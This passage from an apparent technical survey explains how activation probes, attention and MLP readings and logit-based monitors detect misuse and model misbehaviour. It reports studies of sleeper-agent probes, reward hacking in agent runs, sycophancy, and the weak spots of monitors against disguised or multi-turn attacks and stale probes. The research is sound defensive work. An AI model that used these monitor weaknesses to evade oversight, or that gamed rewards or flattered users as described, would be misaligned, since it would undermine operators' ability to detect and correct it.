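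The best way to pool activations across tokens depends on the task. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues predicted the later behaviour of reasoning models. Averaging the activations or reading only the last token was almost no better than guessing, while taking the maximum gave AUROCs of up to 0.95. How the score changed over the whole chain of thought, including its trend and how much it fluctuated, predicted behaviour better than a single reading. By contrast, Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe did very well using only the last token of the prompt.

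The last step is to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on their validation data. Compared with a missed attack, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight, because almost all real traffic is harmless, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half the weight. With these weights, the ten-token-window probe had a test error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The uncertainty is large enough that the probe could be the more accurate of the two, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

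Google has since used these findings in probes on the public version of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's own agents, with a language model as the reviewer in the layer above. By January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also using probes as a first stage before a classifier that needs more compute, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026).

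If a probe can stop the model by itself, as in Khatri's software, the operator has to decide in advance what happens when the probe crashes or takes too long. The software can either release the text unchecked or hold it back, which may interrupt a harmless conversation.

### Probes on agents at work

An agent's session may contain hours of harmless work, one harmful request, a refusal and then more harmless work. An operator who wants to step in needs to know which part is harmful. Alfano and colleagues built their Iris Cyber Probe to identify that part. At each token, the probe compresses Beam's 5,120 activation values to 64 numbers and uses them to update a running memory of 128 numbers, from which it computes a score. The score can therefore reflect earlier messages and fall again after a refusal. Alfano and colleagues trained the probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, on roughly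 a million labelled chunks.

One study compared an activation monitor with text monitors, including one that used the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation data. They then applied the same thresholds to 6,282 new conversations.

| On the test conversations | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
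|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe has a large lead in finding the harmful chunks, but an operator who only wants to know which conversations to investigate would gain very little from it at this setting. With a stricter limit, which allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 80% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 65%, so the probe's advantage is larger when false alarms must be rarer.

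The probe flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 did, mostly in conversations that also contained harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of these supposed false alarms, many seemed harmful.

A language model labelled each chunk by working through a series of policy questions. The probe was trained on this model's labels, and the test used the same labelling method. Kimi K3 got the policy in its instructions and only one call per chunk. The comparison therefore partly measures how well each monitor reproduced the labelling model's judgements of harm, which gave the probe an advantage. On a separate set of single requests, where the probe did not have this advantage, all three text monitors did better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%.

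In one test conversation, a user asked an agent to destroy a company's billing records and presented this as routine clean-up after a customer had left. The probe flagged the request, then the agent's reasoning and the command it issued. Kimi K3 flagged none of them at the same setting.

In about two thirds of the 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk. It came later in 795 conversations and never came in 168. Running the probe slowed the system slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, the system produced 4.8% less text when the probe shared the model's four processors, and 0.6% less when the probe had a fifth processor to itself.

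Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to misbehaviour by the model itself, whereas the cyber probe targets misuse by people. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, ran three leading open models on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test. Its broad definition of reward hacking included copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, and reasoning about hidden tests.

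The researchers took simple artificial code examples with and without cheating, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. To see what the resulting direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a map-making program that hid information in its images to cheat later.

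These passages suggest that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, rather than just a quirk of the code examples. They also suggest that monitoring it could cause false alarms, since a model may activate the direction when it only reads about cheating. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed. That is promising, but hard to judge without knowing how many honest runs the probes also flagged.

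### Few labels and unfamiliar inputs

The reward-hacking probe could start from artificial examples because cheating in code is easy to fake. Other misbehaviour is harder to fake, and real cases are rare. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) examines how to train a probe with thousands of harmless examples and only a few bad ones. In its tests on spam and dishonesty, training on many of the harmless examples usually worked better than discarding most of them to balance the two groups.

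Developers can also reduce their need for real labelled examples. Chrabaszcz and colleagues generated training data by filling in fixed templates, and probes trained on it were nearly as good as those trained on real model responses. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a prompt about the monitoring task before reading the activations. This method needed less labelled data and generalized well to new data, but the model has to process the extra text. None of these methods helps much if the developer's idea of the danger is wrong. Anthropic knew exactly what its sleeper agents would do, but developers have no labelled examples of kinds of deception that haven't happened yet.

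A probe may also fail when its input differs from its training data, as the linear Gemini probe did on long prompts. The ten-token-window probe fixed that problem but still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages. It also missed 42% of attacks disguised by a language model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

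Reflection AI's probe had similar trouble with real traffic. At the stricter setting, it caught 92% of harmful conversations from the company's own simulations but 73% of those from deployment. More varied training data helps, and Alfano and colleagues saw no sign of the benefit levelling off at a million chunks. They also replayed successful attacks that an outside red team's automated system had recorded against Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%, but the attacking system had no chance to adapt to the probe.

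Another possible repair is to change what the probe reads. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes an activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, instead of by its raw numbers. When probes trained on one set of mathematics problems were tested on another, the AUROC was 0.753 with anchors and 0.630 without. Anchors also helped in every test between sets of trivia questions. They made almost no difference to probes for harmful content, which averaged 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without, so safety monitors may gain the least. The method can also allow a probe built on one model to work on another.

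### Model updates and rounding errors

Even if the inputs stay the same, the model may change. A linear probe depends on one direction in one network, and operators regularly compress their models or train them further. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Across different layers and training samples, this made 2,520 comparisons.

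Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in about 2% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, caused them in 43% of cases, or 54% when the model was already quantized. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models fell below an AUROC of 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Across all cases, large drops were most common in probes for personal information (57%) and least common in probes for prompts the model should refuse (8%).

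New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a different direction instead of erasing it. This suggested a way to repair the old probes without labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. In a separate set of 216 cases, the method worked in all 111 that needed repair.

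Duan's standard for a repair was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but the probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original scores. The largest of the models had only 7 billion parameters. An operator also has to notice that a probe needs repair, and nothing visibly breaks when one goes stale, so Duan recommends testing the probes again after any fine-tuning.

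A probe's scores can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order may depend on how many requests the hardware is processing together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then varied the number of simultaneous requests and the numerical precision. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages, which are simpler targets than misbehaviour.

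Only 0.076% of the probe's verdicts changed between runs at the end of the prompt, compared with 2.8% during generation. Most of the changes during generation occurred because the two runs had produced different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed, but in at most 0.15% where they matched. A rounding difference can make the model choose a different word, and the text then continues from that word. When only the number of simultaneous requests changed, a quarter of the runs in one common 16-bit format had diverged by the twentieth token, while none diverged in 32-bit arithmetic.

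An investigator who reruns a flagged prompt may therefore get a different answer from the model and a different result from the probe. To check the original alarm, the investigator needs the original tokens, which the operator has to save during the original run.

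## Residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs compared

Most probes read the residual stream because it holds the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added for a token. A developer who doesn't know which block picks up signs of danger can read the stream at a later layer and may still find them. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which look for sabotage and deception, are fairly typical. They read the residual stream at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way up the model, and divide each layer's vector by its usual length to put all six on a similar scale.

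The output of a single attention or MLP block leaves out most of what the residual stream contains, but that can make it easier to read.

### How a sum can hide a signal

Suppose a request's topic moves the residual stream to between −3 and +3 along one direction. An attention block then adds 2 along the same direction if the request is harmful, and nothing if it is harmless.

| Request | Attention output | Residual stream afterwards |
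|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | −3 to 3 |
| Harmful | +2 | −1 to 5 |

A threshold of 1 on the attention output separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. No threshold on the residual stream does, because both kinds of request can land anywhere between −1 and 3. If the topics are spread evenly over their range, a threshold of 1 on the residual stream catches two thirds of the harmful requests and flags one third of the harmless ones, and the AUROC is 0.78, compared with 1 for the attention output.

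A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of directions, so the topic may also appear along a second direction that the attention block doesn't change. If it does, a probe can subtract the second reading from the first, leaving only the +2. But the probe has to learn this subtraction from its training examples.

A probe that reads two neighbouring layers can also remove the topic by subtracting one state from the other, which leaves only what the layer added:

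state after the layer − state before the layer = attention output + MLP output

In the example, the state before the layer is the topic value. If the MLP block adds nothing in this direction, the state after the layer is the topic value plus 2 for a harmful request. A linear probe with equal and opposite weights on the two states therefore recovers the signal exactly. This doesn't fully replace reading the attention output, because the subtraction gives the sum of both blocks' outputs. If the MLP block added −2 whenever the attention block added +2, the difference would always be zero.

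*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows that a residual stream can carry a lot of content that different prompts share. Tuomi gave Phi-2, a small language model, the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and converted the middle-layer states into scores for words. The top words for both states included common ones such as "not" and "more". After Tuomi subtracted one state from the other, the top words included "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". Single attention and MLP outputs could be just as hard to interpret until Tuomi subtracted the matching output from the other prompt, so reading one block's output doesn't remove all the irrelevant content.

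### Chemical and biological requests

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for a safety monitor. They trained linear probes to detect requests for help with chemical or biological weapons in three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. At each token, a probe read one kind of vector (residual stream, attention output or MLP output) from all layers at once.

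The probe averaged its scores over windows of 16 consecutive tokens, then averaged the eight highest window scores instead of using only the highest. During training, He and colleagues penalised uneven scores on harmless conversations.

The chemical test had 895 harmful prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and 3,127 harmless ones, including university-level exam questions and ordinary chats about chemistry. One biology test set combined about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless chats, and another included both conversations that broke the rules and conversations that didn't.

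He and colleagues scored the probes with log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, so monitors score higher if they raise few false alarms. Guessing scores about 2 out of 100, compared with 50 on ordinary AUROC. On the chemical tests, their best probes scored 96 to 99 on ordinary AUROC, which leaves little room to see a difference, but only about 76 to 82 on log-space AUROC.

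The table gives the best block output for each model and its lead over the residual stream, in points of log-space AUROC.

| Model | Chemical requests | Biological requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP output, 12.0 | Attention output, 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP output, 6.6 | MLP output, 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MLP output, 10.9 | Attention output, 2.4 |

He and colleagues also tried other ways to combine the token scores on the chemical tests. They report that attention and MLP readings beat the residual stream by 7% to 12%, depending on the method and the model. That range overstates the advantage of attention readings. With the researchers' own method, the MLP reading beat the attention reading by as much as 9.8 points, so in the model with that gap, attention was at most about two points ahead of the residual stream.

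The gains for biology were much smaller. On Llama, the attention reading was 1.5 points ahead of the residual stream, and the MLP reading was about two points behind it. Moving every probe to MLP outputs because of the chemical results would therefore have made the biology probe on Llama slightly worse.

The size of the chemical gain is surprising because the residual-stream probe read every layer, so it could in principle have subtracted neighbouring layers to recover each layer's combined attention and MLP output. Either the probe needed the two outputs separately, or it didn't learn the right subtraction. He et al. used the same learning rate for all their probes, which may have suited some kinds of vector better than others, so better training might close part of the gap.

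The results may not extend to monitors for a model's own misbehaviour, because both domains concern misuse by people. The site comparison covers only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and a language model wrote the training data for the chemical probes. He and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the probe, and other work also lacks direct tests of attention readings under detection pressure. The probes also raised false alarms on harmless conversations full of technical terms and on requests for advice about a video game in which players spread a virus.

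### Other comparisons of the three sites

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found a smaller advantage for attention outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. On familiar kinds of data, probes on attention outputs were right 90% of the time, against 89% for probes on the residual stream. Both did much worse on unfamiliar data, at 65% for attention outputs and 60% for the residual stream.

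*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all 36 versions, probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests more easily using attention outputs than using MLP outputs, averaged over layers. The gap was largest in the early layers.

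The study by He and colleagues found the reverse for chemical requests, probably because its set-up was different. Weng and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and read a single token just before the answer, while He and colleagues read all the layers across whole conversations. General harmful requests may also be easier to recognise than specialised chemical ones. Neither study gives developers good reason to choose a site without testing it on the specific danger they want to detect.

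Weng and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each block. Attention outputs made harmful requests easier to separate in the early layers. MLP outputs made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation, although a probe could detect harm from them alone. The information was probably already in the stream before the MLP block, so a probe can work well on a block's output even if the block didn't create the signal.

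In the trained assistants, MLP blocks did more than attention blocks to turn recognition of a harmful request into refusal. Weng and colleagues measured this by converting the residual stream into logits before and after each block, then comparing the scores for refusal words and compliance words. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' positive push towards refusal, up from 23% before assistant training.

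A monitor may therefore gain from reading both attention outputs and MLP outputs. Weng and colleagues built a system that reads attention outputs for signs of harm and MLP outputs for signs of refusal, then decides whether to add a reminder to the prompt before the model answers. They tested it on harmful requests that had previously got through, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. The error rate, averaged across the three types of request, was 30% with both readings, 35% with MLP outputs alone and 38% with attention outputs alone.

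In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether an object appeared in a picture, then tried to predict whether the answer was right. Measures of how sharply the models' attention focused on parts of the image had AUROCs of about 0.50, no better than guessing, while probes on the residual stream reached 0.96, 0.74 and 0.97. This doesn't necessarily contradict the good results for attention outputs, because the study's attention measures only describe where attention was focused.

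But these measures use attention weights, which determine how much information a block collects from each position. He and colleagues' probes read the attention output, which is the information collected. Weights might show that a model attended to a dog's neck, but not whether it detected a collar there. The study is a good reason to distrust attention heat maps as a sign of reliability, but it didn't test probes on attention outputs.

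### Choosing a layer and a token

The best layer depends on the model and on what the probe is meant to detect. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the signal peaked a little before the halfway point of the network. Mann and colleagues recommend starting at layer 31 of 32, 15 of 18 and 25 of 28 in their three models. Combining the last five layers changed the AUROC by at most 0.014, so reading more layers can add very little when they are all near the top.

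The choice of token can matter as much. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared two directions for harmful intent at the same layer, one found from the last token of each prompt and the other from the highest values across all tokens. The two directions were almost at right angles, and removing the first left the second essentially intact. A developer who trains a probe on the last token and then applies it to every token may therefore be using the wrong direction.

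The first token can also distort a reading. In Tuomi's tests, its vector at layer 8 of Phi-2 had a length of 941, compared with about 45 for the others. In a plain average over ten tokens, the first would outweigh the other nine combined by more than two to one. When Tuomi changed only the capital letter at the start of one of the two dog prompts, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 dropped from 4th to 13th place, even though Tuomi was reading the last token.

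In reasoning models, the best position also depends on whether the monitor is looking for harm or refusal. Weng and colleagues tracked both in six Qwen models from the prompt to the start of the answer. Probes could detect harmful requests throughout, but less well in the middle of the reasoning than at the start of the answer. The push towards refusal stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped just before the answer. This measure captures only the push towards words of refusal at each point, so a trained probe may still predict a refusal earlier, as Chan and colleagues found.

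### Steering as a test of what the model uses

Researchers can test whether a model uses the signal that a probe reads by steering along the probe's direction:

new vector = *h* + strength × *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *h* is the activation vector and *w* is the probe's weights, as before. Dividing *w* by its length, ‖*w*‖, leaves only its direction. If the model uses the signal, its behaviour should change in the expected way, and by more than when researchers add a random vector of similar size.

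Kenneth Li and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to make models answer more truthfully, in a method they called inference-time intervention. They steered attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, which each gather information separately. They chose which heads to steer by probe accuracy.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares steering at all three sites. The researchers asked two small models factual questions, then replied that the answer didn't seem right. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that a model then changed to wrong ones. In Gemma 3 4B, probes for this behaviour were up to 99.6% accurate on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs. The table gives the sycophancy rate after steering at each site.

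| Change to the activations | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe's direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP output, probe's direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe's direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP output, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Steering the residual stream or the MLP outputs didn't reduce sycophancy in Gemma, even though the probes were nearly perfect. It reduced sycophancy in Llama by about seven points, but so did steering along random directions. Only steering the attention heads clearly reduced sycophancy. The heads with the most accurate probes also attended more to the user's doubt and the model's apologetic reply than other heads did, which may explain why steering them worked.

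Judging by the percentages, each rate seems to be based on only about 85 questions, so the improvement in Gemma could easily be chance, though the one in Llama probably isn't. Genadi and colleagues also searched for the best number of heads and steering strength. On two other sets of questions, the chosen settings reduced sycophancy by 1 to 8 points.

Steering can also show that two similar-sounding signals are different. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma with Li's truthfulness direction, its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it gave in to the user about as often as before. A truthfulness probe may therefore be a poor monitor for sycophancy, even though sycophantic answers are often false.

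A model may use a signal even when an intervention on that signal fails, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the vector. Mann and colleagues tested this by switching off individual numbers in the residual stream. In one model, switching off the five that mattered most to the probe lowered accuracy on questions about identifying objects by 8.3 points, while switching off five random ones had no effect. In another, switching off the probe's top ten lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and switching off 1,000 random numbers out of 2,048 lowered it by only one point.

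Weng and colleagues copied whole attention outputs from runs on harmful requests into runs on matched harmless ones, which avoided relying on a probe's direction. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. When they also restored the original MLP outputs in certain later layers, refusals fell to 16. In that model, the attention outputs evidently influenced refusal mainly through later MLP blocks. The same change had no effect on refusals in Qwen3.5 9B, so this route may not be equally important in every model.

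### Directions that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Anthropic researchers examined this problem in larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns each word or word-piece in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find these directions, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at that layer would affect the final states at the same token and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts into a matrix *J*, which gives:

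word scores = *U* · norm(*J* · *h*)

This is the usual calculation of logits, except that *J* replaces all the layers above. The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. They found that it contains concepts a model uses to reach an answer without stating them.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

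They then built ordinary directions for these unspoken concepts by averaging activations, as a developer might when building a probe. Only 10% to 15% of a typical direction's variance lay in the J-space. Over 90 prompts, swapping only that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the concept's J-space part fixed. Most of what this kind of probe reads therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

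Even a direction in the J-space may matter for one task and not for another. The researchers gave the model short passages without naming their language. "Spanish" was about equally readable whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text or pick out a sentence in another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French, and its answer to a question about a famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and picked out the French sentence. A probe for "Spanish" would have been correct in all four tasks, though the model used that direction in only two of them.

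The J-lens is a limited guide to what a monitor should read. The basic version covers only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. A mathematical analysis in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the lens mainly reflects a few concepts the model may express soon, so it may be less suited to distant plans. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, notes that the J-space only approximates the model's working space.

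A monitor can still use a direction that has no effect on behaviour, as long as the two keep occurring together. In that case, the developer's only evidence that they will is the test data. If steering shows that the model needs the signal to produce the behaviour, the developer has another reason to expect the probe to work on cases outside those data.

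## The case for reading logits and actions

A language model can cause harm only through its outputs. A plan to delete a company's records does no damage until the model writes a command and the software runs it. A probe may read a direction that has no effect on what the model does, so researchers need a steering experiment to check. Logits don't need that check because they determine the probability of every token in the command, and an action monitor reads the behaviour directly.

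Researchers often judge other monitors by the same standard. Bürger and colleagues use a definition in which monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's actions. By that definition, reasoning text and activations are useful to the extent that they help predict outputs.

The link between logits and behaviour is exact for only one token at a time, though. The logits at the start of an answer give the probability of each possible first token, but they don't determine what the model will write fifty tokens later.

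### What the sampled token leaves out

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and only three tokens have a realistic chance of starting the model's reply. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their sum, which is 99.2 here.

| First token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 4.00 | 54.6 | 55% |
| "Sure" | 3.68 | 39.6 | 40% |
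| "That" | 1.60 | 5.0 | 5% |

If the software draws "Sorry", the log shows the start of a refusal, and nothing in it would trigger a text monitor. A logit monitor could still flag the request because "Sure" had a 40% chance of being drawn. If ten users send the same request, the chance that at least one gets an answer beginning with "Sure" is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. A developer who tests the model by always taking the most likely token would never see such an answer.

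The probability of refusing is the total for all the tokens that typically open a refusal, in this case 55%. The margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" is the difference between their logits, 0.32, which makes "Sorry" about 1.4 times as likely. Such a margin is also a natural baseline for a probe to beat. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*

This is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.2 bits here.

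Refusals can be easy to recognise from the first token. *SDialog* (2025) reports that on harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token, as in "I can't help with that". On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. A monitor can also learn which tokens matter. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline that adds up each token's probability over the first few positions of the answer, then trains a classifier on the totals to predict when a model will fail to refuse.

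Even low probabilities of a harmful answer matter because a popular model answers the same kinds of request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B always took the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

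Token probabilities also make such rare answers cheaper to study. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so Angell and colleagues could sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. They gave each harmful answer the weight

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the less safe version

If the original model is a thousand times less likely to write a harmful answer than the model that produced it, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. Harmless answers get a weight of 0. The average weight over all samples estimates how often the original model would cause harm. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it still needs hundreds per request, so it suits testing before release better than live monitoring.

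The first token can also mislead. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared chat models' first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the answers the models then wrote. The two often disagreed, especially on sensitive questions that the models were likely to refuse. Training can also leave very little probability for the alternatives, so a monitor would have to look for warning signs in very small numbers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about three in ten million.

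A model can give a false answer with low uncertainty. Tuomi had Phi-2 complete a sentence about the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand, and the same sentence about an invented Mount Silverhorn. The model gave a specific height for both, with an entropy of 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one.

### How many logits a monitor needs

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the residual stream's information survives in the final logits. They showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then used probes to predict other facts about the picture from the residual stream or from the logits for the answer. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

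| What the probe reads | Size of the object in question | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 89% | 0.60 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 70 logits | 81% | 1.27 |
| About 500 logits | 87% | 0.84 |
| The same 500, with only the top 20 visible | 67% | 1.55 |
| Guessing | 50% | 2.00 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain little other information, but a few hundred logits contain nearly as much as the residual stream. A monitor that only compares "yes" with "no" misses most of this information. Many commercial interfaces return the top 20 scores, so a customer could run a logit monitor without the weights, though it would be much weaker. Fedzechkina and colleagues see their result mainly as a privacy risk, because users could recover information that a model's owner thought was hidden.

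These were facts about a picture rather than signs of misbehaviour. For refusals, some evidence suggests that the final logits lose a useful signal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that traces of refusal often remained in earlier activations even when an attack had suppressed the refusal signal at the end.

### The logit lens

One way to look for such traces is to convert the earlier activations into word scores. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding matrix *U* to the residual stream at a middle layer:

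word scores at a layer = *U* · norm(*h*)

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the logit lens's output at a given layer as the prediction the model would make if it had to stop there. The logit lens needs no training or labels and can show concepts that have disappeared from the final logits. The J-lens, described earlier, is the same calculation with an extra matrix *J* that corrects for the later layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the two agree closely in the last several layers, but the logit lens becomes less reliable in earlier ones.

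It has trouble there because it treats every state as a prediction of the next word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up basketball as soon as it reads "Jordan", long before "basketball" is a likely next word. The J-lens also counts effects on later words, so it is better at finding concepts the model is holding for later.

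A word that ranks first in the logit lens at layer 10 may play no part in the answer because later layers overwrite it, and information that the model does use may never rank highly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a separate map for each layer, trained to match the final output. But it tends to skip to the final answer, which removes the intermediate steps that would be useful to a monitor.

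Tuomi's 2026 refinement compares two runs:

difference in word scores = *U* · (*h* in the first run − *h* in the second run)

The same subtraction that brought out food words for the hot dog also separated the two mountains. The words on Mount Cook's side included "volcano" and "climbers", while those on Mount Silverhorn's were just numbers such as "1100". The comparison showed that the model had associations with Mount Cook and apparently none with Mount Silverhorn, a difference the entropy of the final logits had not shown.

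A monitor could not easily rely on particular words, however, because a list of warning words that works on one model might be useless on another. Tuomi ran four comparisons through five small models that differed only in the random seed used in training. All five models drew the right distinction in all four comparisons, but on average only 8% of the words in two models' combined top-ten lists appeared in both.

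The comparison can also miss a distinction. At the word "dog" in "hot dog", Qwen2.5-1.5B's highest-ranked food word was around 60th, although a linear probe at the same place gave the food meaning a probability close to 1. A live monitor also rarely has a matching harmless prompt to subtract. Tuomi instead subtracts the average state over 100 ordinary sentences, but this gave readable results only in the later layers. The published examples are the clearest of several hundred, so they don't show how often the method works.

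### Fifteen models and their own refusals

A model's output is also a baseline for judging probes. An operator gains little from a probe that catches no more harmful requests than the model already refuses. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar applied this test to 15 open models from four developers and 38 ways of reading their activations.

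One of these was Latent Guard, an earlier method that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, harmful average) − cos(*h*, harmless average)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, with only fixed formatting text between them. They also calculated the first-token refusal probability, using eight common openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately".

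On familiar types of prompts, all the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.96 to 0.98, so this test was too easy to be informative. The next test used 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. The 1,712 harmful ones sounded more acceptable than the originals, and the 536 harmless ones looked suspicious. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

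To compare the monitors fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| First-token refusal probability | 31.4% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 22.5% |
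| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 39.5% |

A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind did no better than the model's refusals or a text classifier without access to the model's activations. Latent Guard did worse when it read the end of the request, the position its inventors recommended.

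Just before the reply, Latent Guard beat the refusals, but by then it was largely reading the model's own decision. The researchers showed this with pairs of models, A and B, using only the prompts that one refused and the other answered:

coupling = AUROC of A's monitor for A's refusals + AUROC of B's monitor for B's refusals − 1

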